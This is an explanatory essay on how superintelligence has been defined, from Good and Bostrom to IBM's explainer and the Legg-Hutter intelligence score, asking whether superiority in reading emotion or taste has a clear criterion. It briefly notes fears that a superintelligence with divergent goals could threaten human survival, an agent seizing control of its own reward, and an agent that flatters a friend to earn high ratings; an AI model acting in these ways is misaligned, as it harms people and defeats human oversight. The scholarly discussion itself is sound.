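# Superintelligence as superiority to humans in every domain, including emotion and taste

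## What the definition says and where it came from

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A domain is a class of tasks on which one can compare performances, such as chess, theorem proving, or comforting a friend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard definition, and much of the writing on the long-run risks of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on some version of it. Writers for a general audience often add that a superintelligent system would read emotions better than people do, have feelings, and form its own preferences.

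It is much less clear what counts as winning in those added domains. Everyone can see who won a finished game of chess, but when two people console the same friend, or two critics disagree about a poem, somebody first has to decide what makes one performance better than the other. Without that standard, the claim that a machine "surpasses humans" at consolation or criticism has no clear meaning.

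### From the ultraintelligent machine to "virtually all domains"

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces it to a 1951 warning by the mathematician Alan Turing that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". Turing expected people to feel humbled even if they could still switch such machines off. He did not say in which domains the machines would be more intelligent.

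I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's, argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1964, printed in 1965) gave the definition that later writers quote, under which an ultraintelligent machine would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The definition therefore compares the machine with the cleverest person at each activity, not the average one.

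Good never lists the intellectual activities, but the rest of the paper gives some idea of them. One is designing machines, which his argument depends on. He also expects the machine to use ordinary language very well, partly so that a human instructor can teach it quickly and it can later teach the instructor. He expects it to translate, and "perhaps" to write fine prose and poetry at high speed. He raises feeling only as a question, mentioning among the ethical problems whether a machine could feel pain, especially one with chemical artificial neurons.

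Good had already discussed emotion and art in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There he considers the objection that nobody can properly motivate a machine, because machines feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replies that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, and adds that machines might feel pleasure and pain. The first reply does not depend on the second, so Good could credit a machine with goals while leaving its feelings undecided. He also thought that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, machines would still produce music and poetry very fast, but most of it would seem uninspired when judged by the standards of gifted people. He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling exists. Good therefore treated artistic quality as one difference between a very intelligent machine and a merely useful one, though he did not say whose judgment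 of the poems would count.

The claim broadened most in Bostrom's first version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among these fields Bostrom counts social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. Experiments can sometimes show whether a scientific idea is good, but there is no such obvious test for wisdom or social skill, and Bostrom does not propose one.

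He excludes companies and the scientific community, although they do things that no individual can. He argues that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", which implies that conversation is one of the fields that count. He leaves open whether the superintelligence would be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. He treats its motives as a question for its programmers, and calls it contentious whether they could guarantee that it would be obedient or even harmless.

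"Smarter" is also ambiguous. In the same paper Bostrom uses "weak superintelligence" for an intellect with roughly human abilities that runs much faster, and in a 2005 postscript he reserves "strong superintelligence" for one that is also functionally superior. His later book distinguishes three forms: speed, collective (many smaller intellects working together) and quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on that book, compares these to the ways a baker can be better: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The comparison suits proofs, since a mathematician clearly gains by finding the same proof in a tenth of the time, but it is less clear that a friend would gain from receiving the same consolation faster.

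Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the idea from Good to Bostrom through the writers who popularised a "technological singularity", a point at which technical change becomes so rapid that it transforms human life. The usual wording now comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where an intellect qualifies if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition refers to humans, where the earlier one referred to the best human brains, and it drops the list of fields. The phrase "of interest" leaves readers to decide whether comforting a friend counts. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom writes of "many very general cognitive domains" instead, and concedes that this is vague.

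Bostrom clearly excludes superiority in only one domain. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he gives bats interpreting sonar, calculators doing arithmetic and chess programs playing chess as examples of superhuman performance in narrow domains.

A stricter version removes the word "virtually". *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) requires a superintelligence to be "strongly superhuman", meaning better than all humans by a significant margin, or else at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The second option is needed for games like tic-tac-toe, where nobody can beat a player who makes no mistakes, so even a superintelligence could only draw with a careful child. Tic-tac-toe has a known best way to play. The stricter wording makes it more pressing to ask whether consolation has one, and how anybody would recognise it.

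### How feelings entered the popular version

Good and Bostrom both define their machine by what it can do. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* (2023), an explainer for general readers, gives a different sort of definition. It first sorts AI by capability. Narrow AI performs one task or a narrow range of tasks. General AI, which IBM treats as theoretical, would apply its learning to new contexts and manage any intellectual task that a human can. Super AI would reason, learn and make judgments with cognitive abilities beyond those of humans.

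Up to this point, IBM's definition is close to Bostrom's. But IBM adds that Super AI systems will go beyond understanding human sentiments and will "feel emotions, have needs and possess beliefs and desires of their own". It gives no argument for this, and the preceding sentence, which is about cognitive ability, doesn't imply it.

The explanation probably lies in the second half of the explainer, where IBM sorts AI again, by function, into reactive machines, limited memory, theory of mind and self-aware AI. Arend Hintze, a researcher in biology and computer science at Michigan State University, had set out the same four types in the same order in 2016. IBM does not credit him, but it uses the same first example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue.

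In *The four types of AI*, Hintze describes a reactive machine as one that has no memory and responds only to its current situation. Deep Blue, for example, picks a move based on the current board. A limited-memory machine also uses recent observations, as a self-driving car does when it tracks the speed of the cars around it. A machine with theory of mind would represent people as having thoughts and emotions that affect what they do. A self-aware machine would also represent itself and be conscious. Hintze illustrates this difference with the sentences "I want that item" and "I know I want that item".

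Hintze ranks machines by what they can represent, and how well they perform has little to do with it. Deep Blue belongs to the lowest of his four types even though it beat the world chess champion. None of the types is defined by surpassing humans, and a conscious machine of ordinary ability would belong to the highest. He does see a link between self-awareness and understanding others. He writes that people assume a driver who honks behind them is angry or impatient because that is how they feel when they honk. This plausibly explains how people understand others, but it doesn't follow that a machine would have to do it the same way, much less that a machine that did would be better at it than people are.

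Other popular writers adopted Hintze's scheme without linking it to superintelligence. In Cognitive World's *7 Types Of Artificial Intelligence*, which first ran on Forbes, the technology executive Naveen Joshi presents the four types and the three capability levels as two alternative classifications. He attributes "emotions, needs, beliefs, and potentially desires" to self-aware AI. He defines artificial superintelligence separately, by its memory, data processing and decision-making. Bernard Marr, a business writer, also gives desires, needs and emotions to self-aware AI. His example is a machine that feels angry because someone cut it off in traffic, which seems to come from Hintze's honking driver. In Built In's *7 Types of Artificial Intelligence*, self-aware AI has only human-level intelligence, and superintelligence is a separate entry on the list.

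IBM's wording for self-aware AI, with its "own set of emotions, needs and beliefs", is close enough to Joshi's that his article, or one descended from it, is the likely link back to Hintze. But IBM fitted one classification inside the other, putting reactive and limited-memory machines under Narrow AI, theory of mind under General AI, and self-awareness under Super AI. As a result, what Hintze's followers had said about conscious machines now applied to superior ones. *What is AI?*, a page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, repeats the pairing, crediting IBM and listing "Self-Aware AI" and "Super AI" side by side in a table.

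IBM has not used this definition consistently. Two months after the explainer, IBM's page on artificial superintelligence (Mucci and Stryker, 2023) defined it by intellectual scope and by thinking skills "more advanced than any human", without mentioning feelings. Elsewhere IBM requires superiority "across any task a human might be expected to perform", which is about tasks rather than feelings. The claim that a superintelligence would by definition have emotions and desires therefore rests on weak sources. It seems to have come about when somebody merged two lists, and nobody gave a reason to think that the highest category in one is also the highest in the other.

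### Five claims and three kinds of criterion

Together, these writers make or suggest five claims about a superintelligence. It would outperform people at tasks. It would be better at reading emotion, which means inferring what someone feels from their words, voice, face or situation. It would have better taste, the ability to judge quality where no rule or calculation settles the matter. It would have feelings. It would also form preferences, or dispositions to choose one outcome over another.

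| Claim | Good | Bostrom | Hintze, on self-aware AI | IBM, on Super AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better at tasks | Yes, at all intellectual activities | Yes, in practically every field | No claim | Yes |
| Better at reading emotion | No claim | Only if social skills include it | Predicts others' feelings, but no claim to beat people at it | Understands human sentiments, but no claim to beat people at it |
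| Better taste | "Perhaps" writes fine poetry | Only if wisdom or creativity includes it | No claim | No claim; General AI would already understand artwork and essays |
| Has feelings | Open question | Open question | Conscious of its internal states | Yes |
| Forms preferences | Possible; considers a selfish machine | A question for programmers | Suggested by the example of wanting an item | Yes, needs and desires |

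Nobody in the table explicitly says that a superintelligence would read emotions better than people do. Bostrom comes closest, since it is reasonable to count reading emotions among the social skills, but this is the reader's inference. There is even less support for better taste. Good's poetry is something a machine produces, and a machine might write many fine poems without being able to tell which ones are fine.

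The claims are also logically separate. A program could tell from a caller's voice that she is frightened and feel nothing itself, and a person with strong feelings can be very bad at guessing what others feel. Good's homing missile pursues its target, which is a minimal kind of preference, but few would say it enjoys the pursuit. The first three claims compare the machine with people, but the last two don't. Even if IBM were right that such a system would have feelings, having them would not add to its superiority over people.

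The three comparative claims require a criterion for deciding which of two performances is better. In chess, the rules provide an external one. Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 under rules both sides had accepted, and even a spectator who found Kasparov's moves more beautiful would have had to accept that he lost.

The usual criterion for whether someone's feelings have been read correctly is that person's own report. Suppose a woman goes quiet after a phone call. Her brother thinks she is sad, and a program that heard the call infers that she is relieved. She says she is relieved, so the program counts as right. She might be mistaken about herself or sparing her brother, but there is nothing else to check her report against. On this criterion, a reader of emotions can do no better than agree with her every time, which limits how far a machine could exceed a perceptive brother.

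Poems are often ranked by the response of judges. If four out of five jurors prefer one poem to another, that poem wins, though a second jury might have chosen the other. By this criterion, a machine writes or judges poetry better than humans if certain judges would side with it, so the claim depends heavily on who the judges are. If they are all human, human responses set the standard that the machine is supposed to have surpassed.

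The definition matters to arguments about catastrophe because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. He thought people would not need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the usual fear that such a system would act in ways people could not predict, and could threaten human survival if its goals diverged from people's goals.

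## The view that superintelligence is a higher point on one scale

Good's argument works only if each machine in the chain is better than the one that designed it, and "better" means the same thing at every step. On the simplest view it does, because intelligence is one quantity. A mouse has less of it than a person, and a superintelligence would have much more than either. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) gave the most careful statement of this view for machines in *Universal Intelligence*, with a formula that assigns a single number to any agent, from a program that acts at random to a person pressing buttons. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, used that formula to ground a Google DeepMind account of superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*.

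### The Legg-Hutter score

Drawing on many earlier definitions, Legg and Hutter first define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and its environment is whatever responds to its actions. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

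Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

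The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π stands for the agent and μ for an environment. The sum runs over every computable environment, meaning every one whose behaviour a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward, the total it would collect on average if it faced the environment many times from a fresh start. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1.

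K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short loop prints it, whereas a long record of coin flips almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives each environment a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment whose shortest description is 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest description is 20 bits.

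The environments must be weighted because there are infinitely many of them and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Under this weighting, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

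More intelligent agents do not do better every time. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note by answering "Yes", and by the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "Yes" every time. The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the more intelligent answer, because they judge an action by whether it would be expected to succeed given what the agent knows.

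The weights also answer an objection from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states roughly that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally. This score counts some problems more than others, so the objection fails, but the ranking then depends on the choice of weights, which not everyone accepts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

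### AIXI and the case for a continuum

Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose ranking is fairly obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low. A second agent scores higher by keeping a table of which action has worked best after each observation and usually repeating it. A third also remembers the previous turn, so it can master a game that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", which the second cannot. A fourth looks two steps ahead. It will climb a playground slide, which earns nothing on the way up, because the ride down earns sixteen times what resting at the bottom would earn on that turn. Deep Blue scores below the table-keeping agent because it plays chess superbly but can do nothing in any other environment.

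An imaginary agent called AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world and gives each the starting weight 2^(−K). After every observation it revises the weights by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the descriptions that predicted the observation and less to the others. It then considers every future that could follow each available action and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an unfamiliar action is worth trying whenever what AIXI learns from it is likely to increase later reward.

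Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, and the planning would take hopelessly long even if one could. Programs can approximate AIXI from below and get closer with more computing time, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each equal step of improvement. No program can compute the score exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to estimate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and explain that it is hard to make a practical test from a quantity that a computer can only approach in the limit.

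AIXI also ranks highest only on average. Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher expected reward under these weights, but that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. A specialised program may beat it on a fixed set of benchmarks. Reaching the highest point on this scale therefore does not require being better at everything, which is how many definitions describe superintelligence.

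Even so, the formula makes a strong case for a single scale. Chess and translation have little in common, but the formula counts both as reward earned, so their scores can be added. It ranks simple agents sensibly, and the scale has a top. People are somewhere below the top, and nothing in the formula makes the human level a natural stopping place. Legg and Hutter do not know where people fall on the scale. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they wonder whether people would score so far above some learning algorithms.

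Genewein and colleagues conclude that exact thresholds are unnecessary. They name three regions of one continuum. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) refers to a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, "artificial superintelligence" to one far above that level across the board, and "universal AI" to AIXI.

They also give reasons to expect AI to move up the scale. A program runs faster on a faster computer. Its owner can copy it along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share new experience almost directly, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words. These advantages grow with computing power, and human brains have no equivalent. The group therefore thinks AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least if one counts large collectives of AI systems.

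They do report one opposing consideration, from the researcher Neil Lawrence. People can take in and pass on very little information compared with what their brains process, which forces them to form compact, abstract models of the world and of each other. Machines that can take in and pass on much more information might never need such models. Training on human writing seems to supply some of them, but it is unclear whether it supplies enough.

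Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally. Nobody can compute the exact score of a person or any leading AI system. The formula supports the claim that a single ordering is possible in principle, but it does not show that existing minds fit neatly into that ordering.

### When the reference machine changes the order

A program's length depends on the computer it is written for, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A does very well in the simplest and poorly in the other two, while Agent B is mediocre in the simplest and does very well in the other two.

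| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.253 | 0.266 |

B is ahead. On a different reference machine, the shortest program for the second environment might be one bit longer. The environment's complexity is then 4 bits and its weight falls to 0.0625. A's total becomes 0.241 and B's becomes 0.209, so A is ahead, although neither agent has changed.

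Legg and Hutter acknowledge the problem. Their first defence is that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translator program, so switching machines adds at most a constant, the translator's length, to each complexity. But each added bit halves a weight. One bit was enough to reverse the order of A and B, and a ten-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

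They then suggest restricting the reference machine to simple designs. They expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they report that the ranking of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. They concede that no elegant solution exists.

The expectation about highly intelligent agents is reasonable. In the example, an agent C that earned 0.95 in all three environments would beat A and B on both machines, and on any other, because it would earn more than either of them in every environment. The choice of machine affects how two agents rank only when each is better in some environment. If a superintelligence outperformed people in every environment, as C outperforms A and B, it would rank above them whatever the weights.

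But no agent can be in C's position across all computable environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that, in the full set, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. For any agent, one can define an environment that rewards it forever but gives a rival no reward once the rival acts differently. Such environments are contrived, but they are computable, so the sum includes them.

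The same paper, by Leike and Hutter, gives the strongest objection to the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct machines that give the most weight to an environment where any departure from a fixed policy brings zero reward forever. An AIXI that starts from those weights follows the policy as long as the expected reward from doing so is not too small. If the task is to predict a sequence of ones and zeros, and the policy gets every third digit right, AIXI also gets a third of them right, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. Its score on an ordinary machine can be close to the lowest possible. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

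Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and one can argue that nobody would choose them, but there is still no rule for excluding them. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how easily each imitates the others, but found that his method has no stable answer. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine would still leave the standard machine to be chosen.

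Genewein and colleagues write that researchers often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit, but that it may matter in practice. They suggest training on as much data as possible from "interesting sources". They also consider restricting the tasks to those of current and future human interest, though a hard restriction would invalidate many of the guarantees that make AIXI attractive. Both suggestions require people to decide which domains matter, a decision the formula was meant to avoid.

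### Where the reward comes from

In the coin game, the reward is money, and the rules determine when the player gets it. Every environment in the sum likewise has rules that determine when the agent is rewarded. Legg and Hutter wanted to be able to give a goal to any agent, including those that, like a dog, cannot follow an explanation. They therefore added a signal from the environment that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. They compare it to training an animal with treats. The dog always wants treats, and the trainer decides whether sitting or rolling over earns one.

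Legg and Hutter admit that in people some rewards arise internally, such as the pain of touching a hot stove. But if an agent had complete control over its own rewards, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum all the time, which they liken to taking drugs. They grant that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but for convenience they treat it as part of the environment. The score therefore measures success at goals that come from outside the agent. It has no term for the origin of those goals, and two agents with equal scores might pursue quite different things if nobody set them a task.

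The criterion for success also comes from outside. Suppose somebody wants to include consoling a friend. The friend could rate each conversation from 0 to 1, or a panel of therapists could rate the transcripts. These are two environments, and an agent that flatters her might do well in the first and badly in the second. If a program could simulate the friend and the panel, both environments are in the sum, and so is one that rewards the agent for making her cry. An agent with a very high score would quickly learn which of the three it was in, but this would not show whether the friend or the therapists were the better judges of consolation. On this view, a machine can surpass people at consoling only according to a rater somebody has already chosen.

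Legg and Hutter say that consciousness, emotion and similar properties matter for their purpose only to the extent that they change performance in some well-defined environment. They do not deny that these properties exist. They expect creativity, properly defined, to have a large effect on performance, and think emotion may too. Because the score measures only performance, a very high score is not direct evidence that an agent feels anything.

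### Which humans the machine has to beat

To call a point on the scale superhuman, we need to know where humans fall on it. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that there is no "human level". People differ enormously in how well they do any kind of cognitive work, and a machine could be far above them in some abilities and well below them in others.

Genewein and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a machine that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. They suggest comparing it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and culture of 2010. That is about as many people as in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The machine must reliably beat them, and do so perhaps ten times faster, in about a year.

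Genewein and colleagues set the bar this high partly because the machine might itself be a collective of millions of copies, and they want to avoid arguing about where an individual ends. Bostrom had excluded companies and the scientific community from his concept, partly because they do worse than a single brain at things like conversation. Genewein and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining the collective's performance as the best that people could achieve, through either a group of the ideal size or one outstanding individual. To console a friend, for example, the collective could send the person who does it best.

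The date is there because people can do more with better tools and textbooks. A machine that beats today's experts might not beat those of 2040, who would have better machines to help them. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and asking it for the answer. Experts limited to the technology of 2010 could not do that within ten years.

The yardstick is easiest to apply to problems that a field has already spent years on. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum speed-ups that specialists had failed to settle for more than a decade. Past work on the conjecture gives some idea of what a human effort could achieve, even though far fewer than ten thousand people worked on it. We have no similar record of a large, coordinated group spending ten years on one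 poem. It is unclear whether the extra people would improve the poem, or who would judge whether they had.

The paper also considers a definition that avoids choosing a date and a group size. A system would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. In chess, for example, this would mean that grandmasters working with the program could not improve on its moves. This bar could be much higher than the first definition's, because people might use AI to increase their own abilities and keep contributing for a long time.

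Genewein and colleagues reject this "human obsolescence" definition because they think the name is misleading. Even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still be needed to direct the system towards results that people find useful and worthwhile. This is a good reason to reject the name. It also points to a problem with both definitions, because where human approval is the criterion, people remain part of the test however able the machine becomes.

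### Grades and measurable thresholds

Other writers divide the scale into steps. The strict definition of superintelligence, which drops the word "virtually", comes with five grades for performance in a single domain. A subhuman machine does worse than most people, and a par-human one does about as well as most, with some strengths and weaknesses. A weakly superhuman machine beats everyone most of the time and most people all of the time. Only the top two grades, strongly superhuman and optimal, meet the strict definition. The first four grades are relative to humans, so their meaning changes whenever human skill does. The optimal grade is absolute, since a perfect tic-tac-toe player would be perfect even if no human had ever played.

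Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, use percentiles instead. They criticise an earlier definition of AGI, which their co-author Legg had helped to popularise, for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Their first level, "emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the framework lists the higher thresholds as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and finally "superhuman", which means better than 100% of humans. A general system gets the rating it reaches on most tasks, so a few brilliant results cannot raise its rating.

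The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English prose only with prose by people who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible for writing, but it is hard to say who has the skill of consoling others. Nearly every adult has comforted somebody, and the 90th percentile of all adults may be much easier to reach than the 90th percentile of therapists. Somebody must also already be able to rank the performances before a percentile can be assigned.

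A later Google DeepMind framework compares AI systems with a wider group of people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The tests would cover ten areas, including reasoning, memory and social cognition. The result for each area would be the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

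This gives a usable estimate of the median. It is much less informative about the best people, as Burnell and colleagues point out. No practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and the uncertainty in a sample's maximum is difficult to estimate. A thousand adults chosen at random would almost never include a chess grandmaster. This doesn't matter for chess, because tournaments have already identified the strongest players. But no contest has identified the person who is best at noticing that a colleague is upset, so a claim that a system beats every human at this would rest on a guess about people nobody has tested.

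*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) compares machines with teams of experts instead of individuals. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they could use. Chojecki sorts tasks into families, which are much like domains, and compares the machine's average quality in each family with that of an expert team working under the same constraints. The machine's margin is its lead divided by the standard error of that lead. Chojecki suggests a passing threshold of 2, a common standard for statistical significance. "Coverage" is the share of families in which the machine passes.

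For superintelligence, coverage has to be at least 95%, but the same condition requires the machine to pass in every family, which would make coverage 100%. Chojecki notices this and keeps the lower figure "as a reminder". The two figures reflect a real disagreement, because 95% is close to Bostrom's "virtually all" and 100% to the strict definition.

A tiny lead can also pass if the test is long enough, because the standard error shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Suppose a machine leads the experts by an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks the margin is 0.5 standard errors and the machine fails, but with 400 tasks the margin is 2 and the same machine passes. The test can therefore show that a machine is reliably better than the experts, but not that it is much better.

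Chojecki also requires low cost and a steady rate of useful self-revision, among other conditions, so a machine that beat every expert team but had stopped revising itself would not qualify. Chojecki proves that a capable enough self-improving system reaches the top level in finite time. But the proof assumes, among other things, that the system's margin over the experts keeps growing in every family until it passes, which is much of what the proof is meant to show.

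| Definition | Comparison group | Required lead | Required breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict definition | All humans | A significant margin, or optimal performance | Every cognitive domain |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Adults who have the skill | Better than all of them | Most non-physical tasks |
| Chojecki, top level | Teams of experts | Statistically reliable | Stated as 95% of task families, in effect all |
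| Keep the Future Human | Collective human expertise | Far better | All domains |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years, with 2010 technology | Reliably better and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks of human interest |

These thresholds differ, so a machine could pass some and fail others. A machine that wrote better software than any single programmer, but worse software than a large company, could be superhuman in that domain under Morris and colleagues' definition but would fall short of Genewein and colleagues'. On the continuum view, this is a disagreement about where to draw a line. That is a fair description as long as the definitions rank performances in the same way and differ only in where they set the threshold. But each definition depends on someone having already scored the performances. Tests and running costs provide much of the score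 for software, while two juries scoring a poem could disagree about whether the same machine meets the same threshold.

### Limits on any superintelligence

A system very high on the scale is still below the top, and even a system at the top would not have unlimited power. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they describe several kinds of limits.

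Some limits come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Other limits come from having to act in the world. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible to produce. Experiments can also take as long as the process they study. If nobody can simulate a human body precisely enough, even a very intelligent experimenter needs ten years to find out what a drug does over ten years.

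Mathematics sets limits as well. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. A computer could solve many other problems only after an impractically long search. Genewein and colleagues point out that this last limit often concerns the worst case, and that good approximate answers may take much less computation.

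These limits are real, but they settle few practical questions. The authors say it is hard to derive from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

Ignorance is the limit that matters most for reading emotion. Every agent works from incomplete observations of finite precision, and AIXI is the upper limit on what any agent could learn, on average, from a given amount of data. A friend who texts "it's over" may be heartbroken or relieved. A better reader would guess right more often than a careless one by considering her earlier messages, the time of day and what she usually writes when she is sad. But if all of that fits both feelings equally well, even AIXI couldn't tell which one she feels without asking her.

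## The view that intelligence has no single scale

Legg and Hutter could add a chess score to a translation score because their formula assigns a weight to every environment. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any such set of weights is arbitrary, and that without weights there is no single quantity that a superintelligence could have more of. A group of AI researchers including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised.

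The view is older than today's AI systems. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) listed eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and pointed out that nobody has the evidence to rank them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but in other ways its mind is much more limited than ours. Kelly expected machines, too, to surpass people in some ways and fall short in others. Industrial machines as a class outdo the human body at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

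### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel begin by criticizing "human-level intelligence" as a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people stop treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it, as happened with chess. A fixed standard avoids this shift. Genewein and colleagues' definition, for example, compares machines with experts who have 2010 technology, and that standard stays the same even when a machine beats them.

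Critics of the human standard call it unprincipled because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so machines could just as well be measured against apes. People learn languages easily, but they have small working memories, read slowly and cannot do several demanding things at once. This argument counts against using "human level" as a measure of intelligence as such. It counts less against Bostrom's definition, which is explicitly a comparison between machines and humans.

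Vagueness is a more serious problem for a single scale of intelligence. To give a system one overall score, somebody has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each kind counts, score the system on all of them and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if one model does this and gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another model that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

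A single scale would be easier to justify if one underlying capacity explained performance across many domains, but proponents of this view doubt that such a capacity exists. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet there is no obvious reason to group it with solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out of a measure ignores much of what the brain does, but including it requires deciding how much weight to give it. The same problem arises with grasping things with five fingers and responding to emotional cues. IQ tests do not solve it, because a language model can beat the average person on them without having the broader abilities that may go along with skill at IQ puzzles in people.

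Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they reject combining performance across environments into a single score. Humans also succeed only in a narrow range of environments, and they would rank far below dolphins if judged by echolocation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence combines abilities far above ours with failures that few people would make, sometimes within the same domain. Their main example is image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which may be right about a huge range of photographs yet mislabel one completely after a change too small for people to see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot detect,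 though critics often take such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. A single absurd mistake or brilliant result therefore does not show how intelligent a system is overall.

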